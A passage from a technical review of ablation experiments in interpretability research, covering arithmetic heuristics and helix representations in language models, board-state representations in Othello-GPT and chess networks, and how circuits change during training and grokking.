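The comparison is well controlled because the model loses the same neurons in both columns and only the prompts differ. General damage would lower both columns about equally, so the effect is selective, although it is much weaker for multiplication and division. Performance on the other prompts also fell, perhaps because one neuron can implement several rules, or because zero is an unusual value for some neurons.

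Accuracy fell by only 29 percentage points on average, even on the prompts that a rule covers. To explain this, the researchers point to the remaining support from other rules and to neurons that fail to activate on prompts their rule should cover.

### Removing every rule that fits a prompt

The second experiment also removed neurons for the other rules that support an answer. For each prompt, the researchers listed the rules that its numbers and answer satisfy. For "226 − 68 =", the list would include "the first number is even" and "the result is between 150 and 180". They removed the neurons that best matched these rules, up to a set number per layer, and checked whether the answer changed. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons that follow rules the prompt does not satisfy.

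The curves plot accuracy against the number of neurons removed per layer, up to about 80 in Llama3-8B and 160 in Llama3-70B. In both models, removing a prompt's own rules lowered accuracy much further than the control did. The decline required removing few neurons relative to the size of the network, since 80 neurons are only about 0.6 per cent of a layer in Llama3-8B. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined.

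The experiments show that many neurons contribute selectively to each answer and that the model depends on their combined effect. They do not show that the contributions are additive. The researchers did not compare the loss from removing two rules together with the losses from removing each one alone, and they measured accuracy, which changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. An additive network and one with backup rules could both lose little accuracy in the first experiment and nearly all of it in the second. A direct test for "226 − 68 =" would record the logit difference between 158 and a rival answer after removing the range neurons alone, the neurons for results that end in 8 alone, and both groups together.

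An analysis of the model's mistakes gives some support to the idea that small boosts accumulate. The researchers compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect prompts. The incorrect ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit. The difference and the sample are both small, but the result suggests that accuracy depends on the total boost rather than the number of heuristics that apply.

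On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues argue that the model's reliance on heuristics throughout training makes a separate algorithm unlikely. The knockouts are good evidence against an algorithm that bypasses these neurons, since the model could have used it to keep answering without them, but they are not evidence against a shared computation that feeds the neurons. The removed neurons are all in the later layers and could be reading the result of that computation, like the readers in the imaginary network B.

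### Addition as a sum of waves

Two other accounts of addition propose a more unified representation of numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260 until it answered 99.7 per cent correctly. They treated the logits that each layer gives to the numbers from 0 to 520 as a sum of waves. A wave with a long period raises the logits of a broad range of numbers, and a wave with period 2 raises those of either the even or the odd numbers.

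For 15 + 93, waves with long periods raise the logits of numbers near 108. Waves with short periods, mostly about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the logits of numbers that end in 8 or are even. Only the correct answer gets strong support from both.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones from the outputs of all the attention layers, all the MLPs, or both. They did not calculate interactions, but their accuracies allow it:

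| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Interaction, in points | −29.3 | −49.6 |

Long waves matter mainly in the MLP layers and short waves mainly in the attention layers. The model's errors fit this pattern, since its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 without the MLPs' long waves and by less than 6 without attention's short waves.

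When we convert accuracy to log-odds, as with Xu's four heads, most of the negative interaction between attention and MLPs disappears, and their contributions come close to adding up. The negative interactions are therefore weak evidence that attention and MLPs can stand in for each other. For short waves, the losses from ablating each alone sum to 6.67, and the loss from ablating both is 6.94. For long waves, the sum is 7.76 and the joint loss is 8.71. These values are rough because the intact model made only about 18 errors on roughly 6,800 test problems, and the gap for short waves is within the margin of error.

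Zhou and colleagues also found these periods in models they had not fine-tuned. When they gave GPT-J four worked examples, 93 per cent of its errors were multiples of 10, so those answers still had the correct last digit.

### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that the model computes the answer as a single object and then reads it off. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They model the vector for a number a as a fixed linear function of nine quantities, which are a itself and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle traces a helix, so they call the structure a generalised helix.

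Adding or subtracting then means rotating, as on a clock face. If the scheme extended to 226 − 68, the period-100 circle would place 226 at 26, and turning back 68 steps would lead to 58, the last two digits of 158. The straight part of the helix would give the answer's approximate size. A network can compute the rotation with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Earlier researchers had found such a "Clock" algorithm in small networks trained on modular addition.

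In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe four steps:

1. The tokens for a and b hold their own helices.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

For their main evidence, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix's vector for the right number, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. The helix raised it by as much as 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete original vector and 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of the data. At the last position, the helix for a + b, which has nine parameters, sometimes restored more than a 27-dimensional summary.

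They also ablated the helix by deleting its directions from an operand's vector, which hurt performance about as much as ablating the whole vector. This shows that the model gets the number from the helix. It does not show whether the later neurons share a representation of the answer, because a bag of heuristics would need the same input.

The helix also works less well outside addition and subtraction. For integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, it restored less of the answer than the standard summary did, so the model's representation of numbers probably has some structure that the helix misses.

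### Are these the same neurons?

Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark present the helix as a definite algorithm, in contrast to heuristics. Much of their disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that activates whenever the result ends in 8 has an activation pattern with period 10, and it could get that pattern from the period-10 circle of the answer's helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that helices can also model the inputs of individual neurons.

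The accounts differ on how the network reaches the answer. If the Clock account is right, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 write one shared variable, and the rules in later layers read it. If the neurons compute their rules directly from the two operands, there is no shared variable for ablation to remove. In GPT-J, Nikankin and colleagues looked for heuristic neurons from layer 17 onwards, which includes every layer that reads the helix, so the neurons they found could be the ones that read it in the Clock account.

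Removing the helix for a + b at the last position, between layers 18 and 19, would help to show whether rules about the result depend on it. If they do, they should fail together, and if not, they should mostly survive. Removing the helix-writing MLPs one after another would be less informative, because they are spread over five layers and the loss could be gradual.

### Steering the answer

An ablation can make an answer wrong for many reasons, but producing a chosen wrong answer takes a more specific intervention. Du and colleagues tried to do this using the 320 neurons with the largest effects on addition in Llama3-8B. Zeroing all 320 lowered accuracy from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1 per cent.

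They trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the result from the 320 activations, and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To change the model's answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for results ending in 6 and set the top 50 neurons for results ending in 7 to their average activations on those results.

Over all pairs of digits, this changed the answer's last digit to the chosen one 81.4 per cent of the time. It worked 68.1 per cent of the time for the tens digit, but only 39.0 per cent for the hundreds digit, even with twice as many neurons. For the last digit, the average success rate was 49 per cent in Llama3.2-3B and 42 per cent in Llama3-70B. The method also corrected 213 of Llama3-8B's 388 last-digit errors.

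The success rate depended on the digits. Changing a final 0 to a 1 worked 98.6 per cent of the time and changing it to a 9 worked 93.4 per cent, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9 per cent. The digits 0 and 9 are neighbours on a circle of ten digits but furthest apart on a line. Du and colleagues suggest a link with the helix, although changes between some distant digits also often worked (a final 8 became a 3 in 84.1 per cent of cases). If they are right, neurons that seem to handle digits separately share a circular code.

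### Symbols, words and code

Most of these results come from arithmetic written in bare symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for a calculation written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. They ranked the neurons for each format, first with a fast gradient-based approximation and then with exact patching, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. For addition in Llama3-8B, this left 784 neurons, or about 49 in each of 16 layers.

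When the researchers mean-ablated all the other neurons in those layers, the shared neurons preserved most of the performance in every format. Keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought addition and subtraction close to the intact model's faithfulness, while multiplication and division improved more slowly. Removing only the shared neurons made performance drop rapidly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

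Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication, whereas copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

They conclude that failures in one format come from different activations in a shared circuit. That is plausible for the last stage of the calculation, but the shared neurons are in the layers that write the answer, so the copied activations probably carry the answer itself. The original mistake could have happened earlier, for instance if the model misread the word problem.

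The neurons do not behave identically across formats, either. On average, 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons in Llama3-8B received exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, although the sets usually overlapped. Because the researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact, we can learn about the end of the process from their knockouts, but little about how each format reaches it.

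In calculations with more than one step, some components may depend on others in a way they don't in single sums. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, studied expressions such as 9 − (3 + 4), mainly in the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The most important 1 per cent of the connections between components recovered 85 per cent of the model's performance on average. For one group of expressions, the intermediate result became readable at the last position in the later layers, then faded as the final result emerged. If later components compute the answer from that intermediate result, removing the components that produce it should disable the later ones too, however many separate rules each step uses.

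## What has ablation shown about models trained on board games?

Intermediate results are easier to check in board games than in arithmetic. The rules determine the exact position after every move, so researchers can test whether the network represents it. Most of the work uses Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP of 2,048 neurons. Its tokens are the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

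The main training set consisted of random legal moves, so the network learned which moves are legal but not which are good. Its first choice was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues retrained the network on 20 million games that contained none of the test sequences.

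### The board inside Othello-GPT

The mine, yours or empty code described earlier consists of directions in the network's internal vectors. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could read about 99 per cent of squares correctly from the middle layers onwards, compared with 61.8 per cent from guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a harder comparison, summaries that record who played on each square and how long ago but never flip a disc, and finds that the case for a world model is strongest for the mine-or-yours code.

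To show that the network uses this board, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added a direction such as "mine" for one square to the vectors at every layer. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board. Adding the direction reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

The edit worked only if it covered enough layers. One explanation they offer is that later layers still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit. Another is self-repair of the kind that McGrath and colleagues found in Chinchilla. Either would also weaken the effect of ablating a single point.

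More recent evidence suggests that different computations use the same internal representation of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on mixtures of two games with the same squares but different rules. In one variant a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs, and in another it deletes the trapped discs. Probe directions learned from one game could edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own directions.

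### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT has to work out the current position from the whole list of moves in eight layers. It cannot update the board after each move, as a person would, because each update would need the finished result of the one before, and a 60-move game would take about 60 layers.

Finding the occupied squares is relatively easy, because attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have already used. A probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8 per cent accuracy before those heads act and 98.9 per cent after.

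Colours are harder. A 2024 study traced one rule to neuron 421 in layer 1 (counting layers from 0). If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron moves the stored state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This update is correct if A4 was legal along that row, because the opponent has then just captured B4 and C4 and already owned D4. But A4 may have been legal along a different line, so the update is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The same neuron does not apply the rule elsewhere on the board.

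Even this small rule depends on several components. Neuron 377 in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421, and three attention heads switch off neuron 377 if someone played B4 earlier in the game. Without the heads' signal, neuron 377 should stay on and keep neuron 421 inactive. Removing the signal or removing neuron 421 should therefore prevent the same update, and removing both should do no more damage than removing one. The interaction between the two ablations would be positive within this single heuristic, even if the heuristic as a whole were independent of the others.

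The researchers' best guess was that many such rules compute the colours, although they could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. As support, they note that the stored state of many squares rises and falls repeatedly through layers 0 to 4, as it would if imperfect rules gradually outweighed one another.

There is also evidence that rules alone do not fully explain OthelloGPT. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites 2025 work by Jim Maar, who found "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. Singh and colleagues say these circuits are not rule-based.

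The earlier linear-probe results fit this. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a direction that represents "this disc has just flipped", and subtracting it for one square cut the errors on the altered board from 1.69 to 0.49. They also found heads that attend only to one player's moves.

Rules and flip circuits should behave differently under ablation. Ablating neuron 421 should affect three squares after one particular move, while ablating a head that carries flips for the whole board could corrupt many squares at once. If a few heads carry most of the flips, they would be the closest thing in Othello-GPT to the writer w in network B. Ablating Maar's circuits in sequence would be a good way to test this.

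### Neurons that recognise legal moves

Once the network has represented the board, it must compute the legal moves. A move is legal if it fits a pattern of an empty square, then a line of one or more opposing discs, then one of the player's own discs. An Othello board allows 1,036 such patterns. The 2024 study found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns making the same move legal. Each had an F1 score above 0.99, so it rarely missed one of its patterns and rarely activated without one. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns.

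The researchers ablated these neurons one at a time, using games in which one of the neuron's patterns occurred. In layers 3 to 6, an ablation lowered the probability of the neuron's own move by 1.5 per cent on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03 per cent. These must be percentage points, since 1.5 points divided among 59 other squares is about 0.03 each. With ten legal moves, each should have a probability of 10 per cent, so ablating one neuron removes about a seventh of its move's probability.

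In layer 7, the last layer, ablating a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15 percentage points on average. These neurons suppress legal moves. Every legal move was equally likely in the training games, and the researchers suggest that the network therefore has to suppress moves that earlier layers promote too strongly.

The layer 7 neurons may also offset some of the damage from earlier ablations. If they suppress a move less when earlier neurons promote it less, as erasure neurons do in language models, the 1.5 points understate what a pattern neuron normally contributes. An ablation curve that began with the last layer would have a different problem, because removing components would make some legal moves more likely.

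### Ablating one pattern at a time

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by training a decision tree for each neuron, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activation. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons probably take part in less rule-like computations, although a tree with only four levels of questions would also miss a longer rule.

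They then tested whether the neurons matter in the way the trees predict. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They zeroed the neurons that respond to one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. The same neurons were missing in both cases, as in the arithmetic knockouts.

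| Effect of removing one pattern's neurons | Positions with that pattern | Positions with the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's logit | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| Accuracy on legal moves after ablation | 99.4% | 99.7% |

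The effect is selective, especially away from the centre. For the 48 squares outside the middle sixteen, the logit fell by 1.85 with the targeted pattern and 0.68 with the control pattern. The control figures are not negligible, so many of these neurons probably serve more than one pattern. Most moves also kept much of their probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms that predict the same moves.

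Accuracy on legal moves hardly changed because of how it was measured. If K moves are legal, a prediction counts as wrong only if an illegal move appears among the top K. The intact network gives each legal move a probability of about 1/K and each illegal move almost nothing, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above every illegal one.

In one example, the logit for the square D1 was 8.56 before ablation. In one case it fell to 4.05, still well above the best illegal move at 2.19. In another it fell to 2.60, just ahead of an illegal move at 2.26. Only in a third case, where it fell to 1.61, did the prediction count as wrong. The average loss of 1.61 is about a quarter of the original lead over illegal moves in this example.

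The Sudoku network described earlier is more vulnerable to narrow ablations than Othello-GPT, in which several neurons support each move and losing one has little effect. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* reports a large failure limited to one placement in the Sudoku network. Ablating one cell's final-layer neurons lowered that placement's probability by 0.59, and most of that probability moved to the other cell that was ready to fill.

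### Removing whole layers of rules

Singh and colleagues also removed rule neurons in bulk. They selected the neurons that the trees described well and intervened on them in more and more layers, starting from either end of the network and leaving out layer 7. When they replaced each neuron's activation with its tree's prediction, accuracy stayed high. Performance dropped sharply when they deleted the activations or replaced them with their averages, especially for layers 5 and 6.

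The tree replacements show that the network can work with approximate values for these neurons, so the collapse came from losing the information they carry. Replacing the neurons' values with averages gave a similar result, so zeros alone are unlikely to have caused the damage.

Accuracy fell sharply only when whole layers of rule neurons were removed. Removing the neurons for one pattern left it at 99.4 per cent, so the drop does not point to a single shared component. Because accuracy counts each move only as right or wrong, the drop would look the same whether the neurons' contributions add or the neurons replace one another. In positions where two patterns make the same move legal, single and joint ablations measured in logits could distinguish these two explanations.

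### One board, many rules

Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a better candidate for a shared component. Singh and colleagues tested whether the model keeps more than one copy of it. After layer 5, their probe read the board with 99.4 per cent accuracy. They then deleted the directions the probe used and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe reached only 33 per cent, about the same as probes trained on a network with random weights. This is good evidence that there is no second linear copy at that point, although the new probe could have missed a nonlinear one.

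Othello-GPT therefore seems to have many rules that write the board state, one code that stores it, and many rules that read it. Removing a few of the writing or reading rules should do limited, local damage, while erasing the whole code should disable every rule that reads it. The same network can show both patterns depending on which stage is ablated, so the shape of one ablation curve gives limited information about the network as a whole.

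Even the shared code could fail piece by piece, because each square has its own directions. On average, a square appears in about 73 of the board's 1,036 patterns, or 7 per cent. If a pattern fails as soon as the network loses any of its squares, erasing ten of the 64 squares at random leaves about 60 per cent of the three-square patterns intact, and fewer of the longer ones. The share of patterns lost is larger than the share of squares erased, but the loss is still gradual. Total failure would require removing every square's directions together.

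In the second half of a game, the network also seems able to find the legal moves without first computing the full board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg recorded the earliest layer at which a probe got all 64 squares right and the earliest at which the network ranked all the legal moves above the illegal ones. From about move 30, the network sometimes ranked the moves correctly at an earlier layer than the probe got the board right, and this became more common towards the end. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves.

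Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions. The average number of errors was 0.11 with the edit and 1.99 without it. The network therefore uses the board representation in addition to any shortcut. Ablating the representation might do less harm late in the game than early on, and a curve averaged over whole games would hide that difference.

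### Deleting pieces from a chess network's board

A network trained on written records of 16 million human chess games has a similar representation. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, read the state of each square from the network with 99.6 per cent accuracy. He then deleted single pieces from this representation by subtracting, for example, the "my pawn" direction for one square. Each time, he deleted a piece that the network was about to move and sampled five moves from the altered network.

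Before the deletion, 40.5 per cent of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, and most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. Afterwards 92.0 per cent were legal. Karvonen did not plot an ablation curve, but the experiment removed one part of a world model and left the rest working, though the other pawns also became less distinct in the network's representation.

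### Look-ahead in a stronger chess network

The network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, receives the position as input and has no need to reconstruct it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) instead asked whether the network considers future moves or relies only on rules about the current position. They studied it without the search program that normally runs alongside it, on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

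The network has one token for each square of the board, and an attention entry is a number that controls how much information one square takes from another. Jenner and colleagues found a head in layer 12 that often moves information from the square where the player's second move will land to the square where the first will land. They zeroed the single entry connecting those two squares, out of about 1.5 million entries in the network. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

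Removing one number can thus have a large effect, as we would expect at a bottleneck. But in most puzzles it lowered the log odds of the correct move by less than 1.5, so this route is not essential to look-ahead in general. A broader ablation had a larger effect. It targeted heads that attend along the lines on which a knight, bishop or rook can move. In the heads for the piece that would make the later move, the researchers blocked most of the information leaving that move's destination square. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

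Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, showed that the importance of each head depends on the type of puzzle. The layer 12 head mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves elsewhere. Other heads mattered more when all three moves land on the same square. For two further types, no single head mattered much. Jenner and colleagues' puzzles contain many immediate captures (83 per cent, against 47 per cent before filtering), so their average overstates the layer 12 head's importance in ordinary puzzles.

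Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) come closer to an ablation curve in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They zeroed the outputs of every layer after a certain point, let the shortened networks play one another, and rated them on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

| Layers removed, starting from the last | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,268 |
| 1 | 1,670 |
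| 2 | 1,356 |
| 3 | 1,117 |
| 9 | 993 |
| 15 | 351 |

Removing the last layer lowers playing strength by 598 points, which gives the shortened network an expected score of only about 3 per cent against the full one. Removing the next two layers lowers it by another 553 points, and removing the six before those by only 124. This steep drop could occur without a shared model, because layers work in sequence and the last few may be needed to turn what earlier layers have computed into a choice of move.

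The last layer also causes some of the network's mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the correct move but the full network did not. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, and zeroing the same attention entry again lowered the odds of the correct move by a similar amount. But late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and many of the solutions were sacrifices. Steering the network against this preference let it solve 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

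In 63.4 per cent of these puzzles, the correct move was still the network's first choice after the last layer's attention heads, so the final MLP must have replaced it. Ablating that MLP would make the network weaker overall, but on these puzzles an ablation curve that began by removing it would start at zero and rise.

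## How do ablation results change as a network trains?

Most ablation experiments use a finished network, but researchers can repeat an ablation on checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved at different points in training. If a network first memorises its training examples and later learns a general method, the components that support its answers should change, and so should the damage from removing them. If the network only accumulates more rules of the same kind, the damage should look much the same throughout training.

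### Grokking on modular addition

Grokking is the clearest known case of a network changing its method during training. The network gets all its training examples right early on but fails on new ones for a long time. After more training on the same examples, it quickly learns to get the new ones right too.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113 (so 100 + 20 gives 7). They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, but test accuracy reached nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs).

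The finished network uses a form of the Clock algorithm described earlier. For a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, it represents each input a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113. It then combines the two inputs and scores each possible answer c roughly as

logit(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where αₖ is the strength of each wave. All five waves peak at the correct answer, but they disagree about the others. If each had a strength of 1, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.6. A single wave would barely separate them, at 1 against 0.998.

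Deleting any of these five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not. Most neurons also each work on a single frequency. The general method therefore consists of five parallel calculations whose results add up in the logits, much as the contributions of separate heuristics would.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to analyze earlier checkpoints. They wrote each checkpoint's logits as a sum of waves in a and b, then ablated waves instead of neurons.

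- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the waves of the key frequencies, and a constant, remain.
- Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are missing.

A memorised table of answers need not favour five particular frequencies, so its logits should be spread over many. Deleting those five should do little harm to its performance, and keeping only those five should ruin it. With the general method, deleting the five ruins performance and keeping only them does little harm.

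| | Memorising network | Generalising network |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss (key frequencies only) | high | low |
| Excluded loss (all but key frequencies) | low | high |

The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays flat |
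| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

Ablation showed that the network steadily shifted from one method to the other over 8,000 epochs in which training and test loss hardly moved.

Accuracy jumps suddenly while the network's internals change gradually, partly because accuracy changes only when the correct answer starts to score higher than every other answer. Test loss has no such threshold, yet it also stayed flat before it dropped, so the way accuracy is scored cannot be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues link the drop to cleanup, when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removes what is left of the memorised solution.

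Both measures depend on knowing the final method. An earlier checkpoint that used a general method with other frequencies would have a high restricted loss and look as if it had memorised its answers. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found a related problem in a network trained on modular subtraction. The network depended on several frequencies that were not classified as key, and its restricted loss was much higher than its ordinary loss.

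### A small network inside a large one

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) removed neurons to test a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, and found a similar replacement. Every input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the numbers at three fixed positions. The network had to learn these positions from 1,000 examples.

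During training, the researchers repeatedly ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed them in order, starting with the smallest. They recorded the fewest neurons that could still reproduce all the network's predictions. This number fell by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. By the end of training, six neurons were enough in three runs and eight in the other two.

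The average weights of these few neurons were similar to those of the rest until shortly before the jump. They then grew rapidly, while the other neurons' weights slowly shrank. After the jump, the small group on its own matched the full network's test predictions, and the predictions of the remaining neurons got worse. Merrill and colleagues conclude that a sparse subnetwork competes with a dense one and comes to dominate the network's predictions.

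Before the jump, the network needed far more of its neurons, which fits the fragility that Morcos and colleagues saw in networks that had memorised random labels. After it, a researcher could remove more than 990 neurons in this order without any effect, but the next few removals would break the network. Merrill and colleagues speculate that the eight-neuron version has one neuron for each of the eight possible combinations of the three relevant numbers. If so, losing one neuron would spoil the output for about an eighth of the inputs, and the sudden drop in performance would come from a ranking that leaves all the essential neurons until last, rather than from a single shared mechanism.

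The earlier, dense network did not just memorise either. In a separate experiment with addition, a transformer already solved many test pairs before the jump, apparently because its training data included the same two numbers in the opposite order.

### Why the general method wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the replacement by what each solution costs. With weight decay, training minimises

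total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards larger logits and the second rewards smaller weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller weights, and training gradually shifts weight towards it. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while a general one handles new examples without any change. Above some critical number of training examples, the general circuit should be the more efficient of the two.

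Grokking also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this by simulating two lookup tables whose strengths could grow or shrink. One was correct on all inputs and the other only on the training inputs. When the fully correct table was more efficient and slower to learn, test loss stayed high for a while and then fell. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when the two tables were learned equally fast, there was no delay. Because both circuits were tables, the explanation does not depend on whether the general solution is an algorithm or a set of rules.

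The theory also predicts that a network can go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned modular addition and continued training them on fewer examples. Below a threshold number of examples, test accuracy fell almost to zero, which they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. They also trained 200 networks near the threshold, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy, probably because the two circuits were about equally strong.

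Ablation results can change in either direction during training. If excluded loss tracks the general circuit, it should fall again during ungrokking. A network trained on a dataset near the critical size may contain both the general and the memorizing circuit, in which case restricted and excluded loss would both be intermediate.

Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be essential to it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. They also doubt that such sharp changes will be typical of language models. Their explanation needs one group of inefficient circuits that is learned quickly and one group of efficient circuits that is learned slowly, with nothing in between, whereas a language model learns many kinds of circuit with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies.

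### Arithmetic heuristics during training

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Pythia-6.9B changes how it does arithmetic during training. They analysed its published checkpoints every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest at which the model did arithmetic well, to the last at step 143,000.

The share of the final heuristics present at each checkpoint rose gradually over training. A heuristic counted as present at a checkpoint if the same neuron already followed the same rule there.

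The researchers also tested how much the heuristics that later disappeared mattered at each checkpoint. They compared the circuit's faithfulness when it included all the heuristic neurons present at that checkpoint with its faithfulness when it included only those that survived to the end. The survivors accounted for 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution on average. Their share is 100 per cent at the last checkpoint by definition, so it was probably below the average at the earliest ones.

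In the last test, removing 25 neurons per layer from each prompt's matching rules brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. Removing even five or ten did much more harm than removing the same number of other heuristic neurons.

These results are good evidence that the model did not switch methods after step 23,000, but weaker evidence about the training before it, which covers about 16 per cent of the run and some 48 billion tokens. In the modular addition network, the general circuit formed before test accuracy rose, so a study that began at the first checkpoint with good test accuracy would have missed most of the transition. The near-zero accuracies also hide any differences between checkpoints in how strongly the model relied on these neurons. Comparing logit differences after five or ten removals would be more sensitive.

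### Components that change jobs

A component can lose its role while the network's method stays the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed several Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a name mover on the John-and-Mary task after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), weakened just as a head in another layer took on the same behaviour. Performance on the tasks that use these heads stayed stable.

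The steps of the name task also stayed the same. At each checkpoint they analysed, Tigges and colleagues identified which heads played each role and measured how much each step depended on them. Name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70 per cent of the effect at the final step, and there was no major change when individual heads swapped roles. These were simple tasks in one family of models, and harder tasks may allow a model to switch between methods.

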